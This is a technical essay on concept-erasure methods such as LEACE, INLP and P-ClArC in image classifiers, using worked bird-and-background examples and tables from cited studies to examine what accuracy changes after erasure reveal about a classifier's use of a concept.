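In the bird example, x1 is the kind of bird plus noise, x2 is the background plus noise, and the two labels agree in 80% of images. The accuracies below are calculated for this example, assuming the noise is normally distributed. Suppose the head predicts "waterbird" whenever x1 is positive and gives x2 a weight of zero. It then classifies 84.1% of images correctly.

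LEACE replaces x1 with 0.82x1 − 0.492x2. For a waterbird on water, this new score averages 0.82 − 0.492 = 0.328, and its noise has a standard deviation of 0.956, so it is positive 63.4% of the time. For a waterbird on land, it averages 0.82 + 0.492 = 1.312 and is positive 91.5% of the time. Landbirds mirror these figures. Overall accuracy is

0.8 × 63.4% + 0.2 × 91.5% = 69.0%.

Erasing the background thus lowers this head's accuracy by 15 points, although the head never used the background number. On average, subtracting x2 lowers the scores of waterbirds on water, which are most of the waterbirds. Retraining does not help, because after LEACE all representations lie on a single line, at a position proportional to x1 − 0.6x2, and no classifier can get more than 69.0% from that position. The oracle version still lowers the fixed head's accuracy by almost 13 points, to 71.3%.

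Two further heads show how little the result reveals about use:

| Head's score | What it does with x2 | Accuracy before LEACE | Accuracy after LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | ignores it | 84.1% | 69.0% |
| 1.64x1 + 0.6x2 | counts water as evidence for a waterbird | 86.5% | 69.0% |
| x1 − 0.6x2 | counts water as evidence against a waterbird | 69.0% | 69.0% |

The middle row shows the head that least squares finds on this data. It relies on the background, yet after LEACE it makes exactly the same predictions as the head that ignores x2. A researcher who saw falls of 15 and 17 points could hardly tell which head relied on the background.

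The last head can lead to the opposite mistake. Moving a waterbird from land to water lowers its score by 1.2, so the background directly affects the output. But the score has zero covariance with the background, because waterbirds score higher and are more common on water, which cancels the penalty for water. LEACE therefore leaves every score unchanged, and a researcher would wrongly conclude that the head doesn't use the background.

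Setting x2 to zero does not change the first head's accuracy, which is the correct result for that head. However, the background is still decodable, because the sign of x1 matches it in 70.5% of images. Deletion removes only the number that records the background, whereas linear guardedness requires removing every linear trace of it, including the trace that comes from the bird. In a real encoder, no one knows in advance which directions record the background itself, so deletion is rarely an option.

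The drop in accuracy grows with the correlation between bird and background. If the two agree in 65% of images, LEACE lowers the first head's accuracy from 84.1% to 79.9%. If they agree in 95%, as in the Waterbirds training set, its accuracy after erasure is 54.9%, barely above chance.

When y and z are uncorrelated, E[yz] = 0, the concept direction is s = (0, 1) and LEACE only deletes x2. The first head's accuracy stays at 84.1%. The second head, trained on correlated images and tested on balanced ones, scores 81.2% before LEACE and 84.1% after it, if the researcher also fits the eraser on balanced images. Here a *rise* in accuracy is the sign that a head used the background. Changes in scores are therefore worth reporting as well as falls in accuracy.

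The usual control, removing a random direction, can't show whether a classifier head uses the concept or only evidence correlated with it. In a space with hundreds of dimensions, a random direction barely overlaps with any one head's weights, so removing it lowers accuracy only slightly in either case.

### Erasing the class itself

If the erased concept is the object class, linear guardedness prevents any linear head, fixed or retrained, from achieving a lower expected loss than a constant guess. In the bird example, erasing y makes the least-squares head give every image the same score, and the head that uses x1 alone drops to 47.6% accuracy. This failure follows from the definition of the eraser, so it would happen to any linear head, whichever features it relied on.

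A class can remain in the representation even when a linear classifier fails to recognise it. Cai and colleagues applied LEACE to the classes they wanted to delete and averaged the results over 21 settings, most with image classifiers. A new linear classifier recognised 22.8% of test images from the deleted classes, down from 80.1%, while a small neural network still recognised 71.0%, down from 82.7%. LEACE's guarantee concerns average loss on the fitting data, so it allows the linear classifier some correct answers on new images.

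Erasing the class tells a researcher more at an earlier layer than just before a linear head. The layers after the erasure are nonlinear and may be able to rebuild the class from what remains, so the result is not fixed in advance. Just before a linear head, the test is informative only for some other concept, such as the background.

### When nonlinear layers follow the eraser

Nonlinear layers can use a concept even when it has zero covariance with the representation. For example, a representation might be a single number that is 2 or −2 when the concept is present and 1 or −1 when it is absent, with both signs equally common. The two groups have the same average, so LEACE changes nothing. Two ReLU neurons can still compute the absolute value, which identifies the concept perfectly, so a classifier that relies on it would keep its full accuracy after LEACE is applied.

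*LEACE* states that a network cannot use a concept if no classifier in some family can predict the concept better than a constant guess, provided that the family is expressive enough relative to the network. Linear classifiers are expressive enough for a linear head, but generally not for a stack of nonlinear layers.

A fall is also harder to interpret. If the remaining layers compute a smooth function f and the edit is small, the LEACE formula again lets us calculate the change in output, which is approximately −(∇f(x)·s) a·(x − μ). This change depends on how sharply f responds to movement along s near each image's representation. As the bird example showed, s can point partly towards the class. Large edits may also move representations into regions not covered in training.

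The choice of eraser therefore matters. *LEACE* compares its method with SAL, an orthogonal projection that has the same kernel as LEACE and coincides with mean projection for two-valued concepts. Erasing part of speech at every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA language model raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with SAL. The paper concludes that using SAL alone would have overestimated the concept's effect. However, LEACE is an oblique projection, which can lengthen vectors. In early runs on some models, the activations grew until the network produced no valid output, so the team blended in some of the SAL projection to limit their size.

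The reasoning behind Theorem 2 still partly applies if the researcher retrains the nonlinear layers. A network whose first layer is linear and unrestricted can absorb the map F into that layer, so erasers with the same kernel allow the same best possible loss, though training may not reach it.

The table below assumes that the eraser achieves linear guardedness and that the concept is not the class itself.

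| Part after the eraser | Accuracy falls | Accuracy does not fall |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed linear head | The class scores covary with the concept. The head may read the concept or only evidence correlated with it. | Either the scores do not covary with the concept, or they changed without lowering accuracy. The head may still respond to the concept in a way that cancels out. |
| Retrained linear head | The class is harder to predict linearly without the erased directions. Nothing follows about the original head. | A linear head can do the task without the erased directions. The original head may still have relied on them. |
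| Fixed nonlinear layers | The layers are sensitive to the edit, because of the concept, correlated evidence or unfamiliar inputs. | The network can do without the linear trace of the concept at that layer. It may use a nonlinear trace. |
| Retrained nonlinear layers | The erased representation holds less usable information about the class, or the new training fell short. | Enough information about the class remains, possibly including the concept in nonlinear form. |

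## Experiments that train a new classifier after erasure

Oleszkiewicz and colleagues used a method they called amnesic visual probing to study which kinds of visual feature, such as texture or three-dimensional form, matter most for ImageNet classification with an encoder trained without class labels. They retrained the head after erasure, so their results show how well a new linear classifier can do without a feature. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) instead describes amnesic probing as a test of an already trained classifier.

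### Fifty visual words

Linguists have long had labels for parts of speech, but ImageNet labels only the object in each picture, so the team had to build its own concepts. Oleszkiewicz, Basaj and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Probing*, a companion paper that measures decodability without erasing anything, describe the construction in most detail:

1. Divide each image into superpixels, which are patches of similar neighbouring pixels. Do this three times, for 15, 50 and 80 patches per image.
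2. Pass each patch through GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet with labels, and take its representation at a middle layer.
3. Cluster the patches of each class into 25 groups and drop the rare ones. About 18 groups per class remain, or 18,000 in all.
4. Score each group with TCAV, a measure of how much a concept matters to a network's prediction of a class, and discard the 12,000 groups with the lowest scores.
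5. Cluster the remaining 6,000 groups into 50 visual words.

An image contains a word if at least one of its patches belongs to that word, so one small patch is enough for an image to count as containing grass. Under this loose criterion, about half of all images contain 23 or more of the 50 words, according to the counts in *Visual Probing*.

Next, 97 volunteers, most of them students or graduates in computer science and related fields, rated the words. They looked at 12 patches for each word and scored, from 1 to 7, how essential each of six features was to the word. The features come from David Marr's theory of vision, which describes perception in three stages. Brightness, colour, texture and lines belong to the first stage, a flat sketch of the image. Two-dimensional shape belongs to the second, and form, the object's structure in three dimensions, belongs to the third. The ratings produced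 a separate ranking of the words for each feature. These rankings can overlap. For example, volunteers mostly described the grass word by both its colour and its texture.

### What the erasure cost

All four encoders are ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet images without labels. MoCo v1 and SimCLR v2 were trained to match two altered versions of an image and distinguish that pair from other images. BYOL was trained to predict one network's representation of an image from another network's, and SwAV was trained to use one altered version of an image to predict the cluster of the other.

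For each visual word, Oleszkiewicz and colleagues ran INLP on the 2,048-number representations until a linear probe could detect the word no better than chance. They then trained a new final layer for 100 epochs and compared its top-5 accuracy (how often the right class is among the five highest-scoring ones) with that of a layer trained on the original representations. They removed words one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked for each feature. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, after they removed five words, and its last row averages the four encoders.

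| Encoder | Accuracy before | Brightness | Colour | Texture | Lines | Shape | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v1 | 82.5% | 3.09 | 4.27 | 3.84 | 4.04 | 2.98 | 4.73 |
| SimCLR v2 | 86.0% | 2.00 | 2.44 | 1.60 | 1.68 | 2.51 | 2.51 |
| BYOL | 86.5% | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.35 | 2.75 | 2.36 | 3.49 |
| SwAV | 92.4% | 2.20 | 2.94 | 1.56 | 1.85 | 1.00 | 2.09 |
| Average | 86.9% | 2.82 | 3.26 | 2.34 | 2.58 | 2.21 | 3.21 |

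The paper's main conclusion is that removing form hurts classification much more than removing texture. Removing form did hurt more in all four encoders, by between 0.5 and 1.1 points. But on average, removing colour hurt as much as removing form, and removing two-dimensional shape hurt the least, so the results don't support a general preference for structure over surface. The paper also says that every encoder except MoCo v1 is least sensitive to texture. In its own results, however, removing shape hurt SwAV less than removing texture did, and the two effects differ by a hundredth of a point in BYOL.

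The order also depends on how many words the team removed. When they removed only a few, erasing brightness or colour caused the largest loss of accuracy in SimCLR v2, BYOL and SwAV, and the loss from erasing form grew later. In some cases, such as shape in SwAV, accuracy hardly changed after the second or third word, possibly because the remaining words shared directions with those already erased.

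Oleszkiewicz and colleagues also compared these falls with how well a probe could detect the words. They report correlations from 0.14 for SimCLR v2 to 0.52 for MoCo v1, and conclude that decodability is a poor guide to a feature's effect on classification. The evidence for this is weaker than it appears, because each correlation seems to rest on six features, not 50 words. Correlating the six falls in each row above with the six AUROCs that *Visual Probing* lists for the same encoder reproduces both figures. With six points, a correlation of 0.52 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.5 to 0.94, which is compatible with anything from no relationship to a very strong one.

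In SimCLR v2, probes detected line words and form words almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.852 and 0.854, yet removing the form words lowered performance by 2.51 points and removing the line words lowered it by 1.68. That difference could reflect the importance of form or the way the experiment removed the words.

### Does form matter more than texture?

The paper reports no error bars. Form led texture in all four encoders, so its lead is unlikely to be an accident of training one head. However, the same words were erased from all four, so they are not four independent tests of the claim about form. Erasing five different form words might have given a different result.

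The words are also tied to the classes. They began as clusters within single classes, and the TCAV filter kept those that mattered most to a classifier's predictions. Fur, for instance, is evidence for an animal. Erasing a word removes linear information about every class in which the word is unusually common or rare, and retraining a linear head cannot recover it. If form words separate the classes better than texture words do, erasing them will reduce accuracy more, even if an encoder represents form and texture equally well. The paper does not report how well the word labels alone predict the class, which would help check whether form words do separate the classes better.

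INLP may then have removed different amounts of information for different words. If one word takes 40 rounds to erase and another takes five, INLP removes eight times as many directions for the first, leaving less information for the new head to use. The paper does not report how many rounds any word took. The BERT study removed random directions for comparison, but this team did not. The missing counts matter because the drops are small, and earlier work on text showed that the surplus directions INLP removes can cause a drop of several points by themselves. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) repeated the BERT experiments and found that INLP altered the model much more than mean projection or LEACE did, although all three greatly reduced probe accuracy.

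Even with the counts, one could not tell how large each concept is. Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* that the number of rounds can change when the information in a representation stays the same. For example, suppose S and N are independent, normally distributed numbers, and the concept is the sign of S. If the representation is (S, N), the probe uses only the first number, and erasure takes one round. The representation (S + N, N) holds the same information, because a probe can recover S by subtraction. But projecting out that probe's direction, (1, −1), leaves the sum of the two numbers, S + 2N. A new probe can still predict the concept from this sum, so erasure needs a second round.

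Jin and colleagues saw the same effect with probes trained on finite samples. With the original coordinates, the procedure stopped after one round in all 20 runs. They also tried five ways of mixing the coordinates, and for each one the procedure took at least two rounds in all 20 runs. A visual word may therefore need many rounds because of the coordinates an encoder happens to store it in. LEACE or mean projection would avoid this, since either removes one direction per word and at most five per feature.

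A different kind of experiment partly supports the claim about texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) altered the images and left the classifiers unchanged. A ResNet-50 trained with labels kept 80% of its original accuracy when a filter smoothed away texture. It kept 83% when the researchers cut each image into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces, but only 28% with a 6 by 6 grid, which breaks up local shapes as well as the overall outline.

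The two alterations were not equally strong. By the researchers' own measures, a nearly identical filter left about half of the texture in place, while shuffling a 6 by 6 grid left less than a fifth of the shape. The result also depends on training, since a ResNet-50 trained with a more modern recipe kept 62% of its accuracy under the same shuffling. These findings give reason to doubt that texture dominates, but they don't confirm the ranking from amnesic visual probing, in which removing two-dimensional shape reduced performance the least. The two studies also define shape differently, as the arrangement of edges across a picture in the shuffling study and as volunteers' ratings of small patches in amnesic visual probing.

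Amnesic visual probing supports only the narrow conclusion that a linear head had somewhat less information about ImageNet classes after INLP removed five words that volunteers associated with form than after it removed five words associated with texture. I would not use the study to say what any deployed classifier relies on.

### Backgrounds and gender

Later work tested erasure and retraining on tasks where the right answer is easier to judge. In *Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and on CelebA, and reduced its last-layer representations to 300 dimensions. For Waterbirds, they erased the background and trained a new linear classifier for the kind of bird. For CelebA, they erased the person's sex and trained one for blond hair. They used the same procedure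 as work that ranks concepts, but their aim was a classifier that works on new data.

The experiments varied how often the class and the concept agreed in the training set, from 50% of images (no correlation) to 90%. In the test set, the two were always uncorrelated. The table shows test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Dataset | Agreement in training | No erasure | INLP | LEACE | R-LACE | JSE |
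|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 50% | 89.7% | 90.0% | 89.6% | 89.7% | 89.7% |
| Waterbirds | 90% | 86.7% | 82.0% | 78.5% | 77.5% | 90.4% |
| CelebA | 50% | 86.0% | 85.8% | 86.1% | 86.1% | 85.9% |
| CelebA | 90% | 78.9% | 73.0% | 73.5% | 73.4% | 84.9% |

Erasure barely lowered accuracy when the background and the bird were uncorrelated. At 90% agreement between them, INLP, LEACE and R-LACE lowered accuracy by between 5 and 9 points. The background carries no information about the bird in this test set, so a classifier that ignored it perfectly would lose no accuracy. The drop must therefore come from the erasers' effect on the evidence about the bird, although an amnesic reading would take it as a sign that the background is important for recognising birds.

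At 90% agreement and without erasure, the classifier recognised 98.4% of landbirds on land and 77.5% of those on water, so it clearly relied on the background. After LEACE, the figures were 61.1% and 91.1%. The new head still used the background, but in reverse, treating land as evidence against a landbird. The worked example in the previous section shows the same pattern, where LEACE leaves a score proportional to x1 − 0.6x2, so water counts against a waterbird.

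He and colleagues found a related pattern on CelebA, across 85 pairs and four encoders. After LEACE, classifiers lost accuracy mainly on comparisons between images from different groups, and linear classifiers lost more than small neural networks did.

The last column of the table shows results for joint subspace estimation (JSE), the method Holstege and colleagues propose. JSE trains a concept probe and a class probe together and forces their weight vectors to be orthogonal, so that the concept probe cannot rely on the class direction. It removes a direction only if that direction predicts the concept better than it predicts the class. On Waterbirds at 90% agreement, JSE raised accuracy by 3.6 points, while LEACE lowered it by 8.2. Accuracy in the worst group was 87.8% with JSE, 72.4% without erasure and 61.1% with LEACE.

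To do this, JSE gives up linear guardedness. It keeps directions that predict the class well even if they also carry some information about the background, and it assumes that class and concept occupy orthogonal parts of the representation. It performed less well on a text dataset, where the team suspects that fine-tuning had made the two overlap. Still, two reasonable erasers changed accuracy after retraining in opposite directions for the same concept, so the result depends heavily on the eraser. The visual-word experiment is open to the same objection, because its concepts are correlated with ImageNet classes and it used only one eraser.

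### The same erased features with an old and a new head

Cai and colleagues tested both the deployed classifier and a newly trained one on the same erased features. In one test, they deleted five of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs, from the features of a ResNet-18. One method they compared, POUR-P, projects out the deployed classifier's directions for the deleted classes. Afterwards, that classifier recognised none of the test images from those classes, but a new linear classifier trained on the edited features recognised 79.6% of them.

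A study that reported only the retrained result would have missed the old head's complete dependence on the directions that POUR-P removed.

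## Experiments that leave the classifier unchanged, from ImageNet networks to CLIP

Finding out whether an existing classifier uses a concept requires applying its unchanged head to the edited representations. Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) did this for hundreds of concepts, each named by an ordinary English word, in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*. They tested zero-shot CLIP, which classifies images from class names alone, and two older ImageNet networks, ResNet18 and VGG19, after fine-tuning the last linear layer of each. Their images came from RIVAL-10, which has ten ImageNet classes of animals and objects, and EuroSAT, which has satellite pictures of ten kinds of land.

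### Sufficient and necessary sets of concepts

Erasing one concept at a time can miss a concept that the classifier uses. If a network can recognise a ship from either the sea or the cargo, erasing only the sea may change nothing. Canizales and colleagues therefore look for sets of concepts, separately for each image:

- A set is *sufficient* if the prediction stays the same when they keep these concepts and erase all the others in the vocabulary.
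- A set is *necessary* if the prediction changes when they erase these concepts and keep all the others.

Both kinds of set are meant to be minimal, so that no concept can be dropped. One image can have many sets of each kind. For example, "harbour" alone is sufficient for some correctly classified ships.

The concepts come from CLIP's text encoder, so nobody has to label images to define them. The procedure is as follows:

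1. For each of 150 to 300 words, encode dozens of captions such as "a photo of a taxi" and average the results into a concept vector.
2. Fit a linear map from the network's representations to CLIP's embeddings of the same images, and a second linear map back.
3. Take an image's representation into CLIP's space, erase some concepts there, and bring the result back.
4. Apply the network's own head and see whether the predicted class has changed.

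The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine between the image's embedding and the concept vector, after subtracting averages from both. A negative strength means the image resembles the concept less than usual. Erasure sets the strength to zero, so erasing "flight" from a photograph of a car can raise its resemblance to flight.

Step 3 is a weak point for VGG19. VGG19's representation has 4,096 numbers and CLIP's has 512, so mapping linearly to CLIP's space and back discards at least 3,584 dimensions. Canizales and colleagues checked the maps with linear detectors, trained to output 1 when a concept is present and 0 when it is absent. On one set of images, the detector for horns gave 0.99 on the original VGG19 representations. The round trip alone lowered this to 0.44, and erasing "horns" in CLIP's space lowered it further to 0.28, so the maps removed more of the horn signal than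 the eraser did. The corresponding figures for ResNet18 were 0.77, 0.65 and 0.42.

A set of concepts is strictly sufficient only if the prediction stays the same whichever other concepts are erased. With 300 words, there are too many combinations to test. Canizales and colleagues therefore assume that the head is *monotonic*, meaning that restoring an erased concept never changes a prediction away from the original class. Under this assumption, they only need to test the case in which all the other concepts are erased.

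They tested the monotonicity assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, one by one, to sets that had already passed. The sets remained sufficient in 53% to 99% of checks, depending on the network and the class. At the lower end, a "sufficient" set is sufficient only under the one erasure that the search tested. The results for necessary sets are more reliable, because the paper proves, without assuming monotonicity, that a set which is minimal under the simplified test is also minimal under the full definition. However, the proof applies only if the search checks all smaller subsets. The exhaustive search does this for sets of one or two concepts, but the faster search drops one concept at a time and could miss a smaller set if the head isn't monotonic.

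### How far three erasers agree

Canizales and colleagues ran the search with three erasers. Two of them are LEACE, fitted here on 500 images, and SpLiCE, a method by Bhalla and colleagues that is unrelated to SPLINCE. SpLiCE approximates an embedding as a sparse sum of word vectors with non-negative weights. It erases a word by replacing the embedding with the sum minus that word, which also removes anything the words failed to capture. In VGG19, replacing the embedding with the full sum often changed the prediction before any word was dropped, so the team left SpLiCE out for that network.

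They introduce the third eraser themselves. It makes the smallest edit that sets the erased concepts' scores to zero and keeps every other concept's score exactly as it was. With the concept vectors as the columns of a matrix C, and t as the list of desired scores, an embedding z becomes

r = z − C(CᵀC)⁺(Cᵀz − t),

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse. Suppose that "taxi" is the direction (1, 0), "van" is (0.6, 0.8), and an image has the embedding (1, 1). The image's score for "van" is 1.4. Simply projecting out "taxi" gives (0, 1), and the "van" score drops to 0.8. The orthogonal eraser gives (0, 1.75), which keeps it at 1.4. If the head scores "car" along (0.8, 0.6), the car score falls from 1.4 to 0.6 with the simple projection but only to 1.05 with the orthogonal eraser.

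The table compares the necessary sets that the three methods found for images the networks classified correctly. "Not" marks a concept with negative strength.

| Images | Eraser | Necessary sets of one or two concepts, per image | Most widespread necessary set, and share of images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frogs, CLIP | orthogonal | 0.1 | reptile, insect, snail, not pigeon, not beef, not wheat (10%) |
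| Frogs, CLIP | SpLiCE | 30.0 | reptile (99%) |
| Frogs, CLIP | LEACE | 75.0 | insect, not monarch (78%) |
| Deer, CLIP | orthogonal | 3.6 | wildlife, hunting, rack, forest (24%) |
| Deer, CLIP | SpLiCE | 15.2 | goat (41%) |
| Deer, CLIP | LEACE | 206.2 | hunting (58%) |
| Cars, ResNet18 | orthogonal | 3.5 | drive, not flight, not animal, not wild, not hunter, not farm (19%) |
| Cars, ResNet18 | SpLiCE | 10.4 | civic (47%) |
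| Cars, ResNet18 | LEACE | 258.6 | wheel, not barrier (89%) |

The erasers pick out words on the same general subject for each class, such as driving for cars and small animals for frogs. They give different results when used for amnesic probing, which tests whether CLIP needs a concept such as "reptile" to recognise a frog. The result is yes for 99% of images with SpLiCE and 63% with LEACE, while removing one or two concepts with the orthogonal eraser hardly ever changed the prediction.

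The erasers' definitions probably explain much of this. The orthogonal eraser preserves the scores of near-synonyms, which still carry most of the evidence for the class. LEACE removes everything that covaries linearly with the concept, and for "reptile" that includes much of what makes an image look like a frog. A fixed linear head responds to any such covariance, as the algebra for fixed heads showed. LEACE's covariance matrix, in 512 dimensions, was also estimated from only 500 images, so we can conclude little about other images from its guarantee.

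There is less to compare for sufficient sets, because LEACE needs a new fit for each combination of concepts and the search usually ran out of time before finding a sufficient set. It succeeded only for crops that CLIP mistook for a highway, where the most common set covered 2% of the images.

The results were more consistent for misclassified images. For horses that CLIP misclassified as cars, "taxi" was a necessary set in 100% of images with both SpLiCE and LEACE and in 67% with the orthogonal eraser, though judging from the percentages, there seem to have been only nine such images. An analyst could reasonably follow this up by looking for vehicles in the background.

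Some of the words are implausible as explanations. When the orthogonal eraser removed "modest" or "memorial" from VGG19's representations of satellite pictures of annual crops, the prediction changed in 90% of images. Removing "jacket" changed it in 78%. The network is unlikely to be recognising jackets in these pictures. Either these text directions coincide with something else in the representation, or an edit of this size disrupts the prediction whichever word it is meant to remove. The percentages also exclude images whose prediction survived the removal of the entire vocabulary, because no set of words could explain them.

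The team also used an image generator to remove the concepts in some necessary sets from the photographs themselves. The networks still assigned 96% of the edited photographs to their original class, and the embeddings still contained the concepts the generator had removed.

### Projecting out artefacts

Other researchers erase concepts from trained classifiers to repair them. A classifier may rely on an artefact of the training data, such as a plaster beside harmless moles. Researchers call this a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues (2019), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, introduced a projective method against it, P-ClArC, which estimates a direction v for the artefact at some hidden layer and inserts the edit

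h(a) = a − v vᵀ(a − m),

where a is the representation at that layer, v has length one, and m is the average representation of images without the artefact. All other layers stay as they were. This is an orthogonal projection followed by a shift, so along v every image ends up at the level of an average clean image.

Applying the shift to clean images tests whether v carries only information about the artefact. If it did, these images would already be close to the clean average along v, and the shift would barely affect them. Any large loss of accuracy on clean images can't come from removing the artefact, because they don't contain it.

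In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) ran this check on ISIC2019, a collection of skin-lesion photographs. They removed three artefacts that correlate with the diagnosis: plasters, skin markings and light reflections. They also tested a successor, R-ClArC, which applies the same edit only under a condition. The condition can be that the network predicts a class linked to the artefact, that a detector finds the artefact, or both.

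| Network | Clean accuracy, unedited | P-ClArC | R-ClArC, lowest and highest of three conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 83.3% | 61.0% | 83.0–83.3% |
| VGG16 | 79.5% | 63.8% | 78.2–79.2% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3% | 51.5% | 78.6–84.4% |

P-ClArC lowered accuracy by 16 to 34 points on images without any of the three artefacts. For EfficientNet-B0, the average F1 score (which combines precision and recall for each diagnosis) fell from 82.0% to 8.5%. ISIC2019 has eight diagnoses, and a network with the same accuracy as the edited one would score 8.5% if it gave every image the most common label. The edit had apparently stopped the network from distinguishing lesions at all. The share of the network's attribution on the artefacts, measured by a heatmap method, fell only from 11.2% to 9.9%.

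The problem is that clean images also vary along the reflection direction. Photographs with pale skin or white patches scored high on "reflection", although these features may matter for the diagnosis. A poor estimate of the direction is not the obvious explanation, because Bareeva and colleagues used the better of two candidates. They created pairs of images with and without a reflection and compared the resulting change in the representation with each candidate. The weights of a linear classifier had an average cosine of 0.34 with the true change. The direction they used, a "pattern" direction that follows the covariance with the label as mean projection does, had a cosine of 0.62.

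A second experiment used synthetic birds of two classes. The team added a green box to a third of the training images of class 0 and relabelled them as class 1, so that the networks learned to predict class 1 whenever they detected the box. After P-ClArC, ResNet18 had the scores of a network that always predicts class 0. Its accuracy on clean birds fell from 98.8% to 40.1%, with an average F1 of 28.6%, while its accuracy on birds with a box rose from 12.1% to 100% because every test bird with a box belonged to class 0. With the same method, VGG16 had the scores of a network that always predicts class 1, which were 59.9% on clean birds and 0% on birds with a box.

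With R-ClArC and the artefact detector, ResNet18 scored 97.6% on clean birds and 97.0% on birds with a box. The edited network predicts "class 0" for every image, so these scores are due to the detector, and a rule that predicted "class 0" whenever the detector fired would do as well. On skin lesions, R-ClArC is an improvement for someone who wants a usable classifier. But it improves results by not applying the edit to most clean images, so it reveals little about what the erased direction contains.

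*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes another related method, RR-ClArC, as generally better than P-ClArC. However, RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network, so the result no longer applies to the original classifier.

### An ablation that measured only the probe

*From Edges to Depth* (Sanghavi, 2026) examined ViT-B/16, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet classes, without changing the network or testing what information it uses. The network cuts each image into 196 patches and computes 768 numbers for each patch at every layer. Sanghavi trained linear probes on these numbers to predict how far away the surface in each patch was, using photographs of rooms with measured depths. At the eighth of twelve layers, the average error was 0.88 metres.

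Sanghavi then projected out the probe's own weight direction. The error rose by 49% to 165%, depending on the layer. He reports that projecting out random directions changed it by less than 1%. He calls this the strongest single result in the causal argument that the network actively maintains depth information.

The error here is that of the probe, which predicts a patch's depth as w·h + b, where h is the patch's representation. After the projection, w·h is zero for every patch, so the probe predicts the same depth, b, everywhere. The error of any probe that did better than this constant must therefore increase, even if the classifier ignores the property being probed. The size of the increase depends on how good the probe was and how far b is from typical depths. It doesn't show how concentrated the depth signal is, although Sanghavi interprets the differences between layers this way.

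Random directions don't solve the problem, because in 768 dimensions they barely overlap with w. (The reported error increases also exceed 1% in places, with rises of about 9% at the input layer and 1.6% at the sixth.) Sanghavi also removed the direction gradually, but this shrinks the term w·h gradually, so a smooth rise in error isn't evidence either.

Sanghavi concedes in his limitations that the ablation shows the direction matters to the probe, and that a causal claim would require intervening on the classification output. The experiment he describes is easy to set up, since it only requires projecting out the direction at layer 8, running the remaining four layers, and comparing the predicted classes with those of the unedited network. He also uses depth probes to measure the outcome of his additional tests, which swap the depth component between two images. The study therefore shows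 that depth is linearly decodable from this network, but not whether the network uses depth to classify images.

### CLIP's head, seen from the text side

CLIP makes the right measurement easy, because its class names already form a fixed head. For an image embedding x and a text vector tₖ of length one, the score of class k is

x·tₖ / ‖x‖.

The shared factor 1/‖x‖ doesn't affect which class scores highest, so the head is linear for the purpose of predicting a class, but it does affect confidence. CLIP multiplies the scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities. If erasure shortens the embedding, dividing by the new length increases the differences between class scores. Changes in probability after erasure therefore reflect this rescaling as well as the change in the embedding's direction.

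Linearity also means that one can remove a direction from either the image vectors or the class vectors. If P is an orthogonal projection, then (Px)·tₖ = x·(Ptₖ), so the predictions are the same. The equality breaks if one then rescales the projected class vectors to length one, because this divides each class's score by a different number. Two classes whose projected vectors differed only in length would then receive identical scores.

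CLIP's image and text embeddings occupy separate regions of the shared space, a separation called the modality gap. Canizales and colleagues correct for it by subtracting the average image embedding from each image embedding and the average text embedding from each concept and class vector, then rescaling. This gives every class a different offset and new weights. Their "zero-shot CLIP" is therefore a fixed linear head, but it differs from the head a user gets by comparing raw embeddings.

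The gap also affects erasure. All caption vectors share a large component. If one projects out the raw vector for "a photo of a man", the size of the edit depends partly on this shared component, so the edit also changes the vectors of images with no man in them. First subtracting the vector for "a photo of a woman" cancels the shared component and leaves a direction that concerns gender. For a concept without an opposite, one can subtract an average text vector instead.

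### Directions from prompts and directions from images

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues made prompts a standard source of erasure directions in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts* (2023). They described an unwanted attribute, such as gender or background, in words and projected its directions out of CLIP's text embeddings. Because projection alone can be imprecise, they added a calibration step that pulls together the embeddings of prompts that should mean the same for the task, such as prompts describing the same bird on land and on water. By the identity above, projection without calibration amounts to editing the image embeddings and keeping the head fixed.

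Mean projection and LEACE instead take the direction from labelled images, but that direction also includes whatever correlates with the concept in those images.

The bird example shows how much this can matter. There the direction from labelled images is (0.6, 1), which includes part of the evidence for the bird. Suppose that a prompt about water gave exactly (0, 1), the background alone. Removing it would have these effects on the three heads compared earlier:

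| Head's score | Accuracy before | After LEACE | After removing (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1, which ignores the background | 84.1% | 69.0% | 84.1% |
| 1.64x1 + 0.6x2, which counts water towards "waterbird" | 86.5% | 69.0% | 84.1% |
| x1 − 0.6x2, which counts water against it | 69.0% | 69.0% | 84.1% |

With this direction, accuracy changes by 0, −2.4 and +15.1 points, which correctly separates the three heads, as LEACE could not. So a clean direction from text would be a better tool for amnesic probing than one that guarantees linear guardedness.

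However, removing the direction obtained from prompts doesn't achieve guardedness. If u is the removed direction, of length one, and d is the difference between the group averages, then d − (u·d)u remains, which is zero only when u and d are parallel. In the example, a probe can still decode the background from the evidence about the bird. A researcher who uses prompts therefore can't assume that no probe will find the concept afterwards, and must argue instead that what remains comes from other properties.

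Real prompts may not give such clean directions. CLIP learned from captions, and people who write about water also write about ducks and boats, so "a photo of water" may point partly towards waterbirds. The necessary sets with "jacket" and "memorial" suggest that a word's direction needn't match what the word means in a given set of images.

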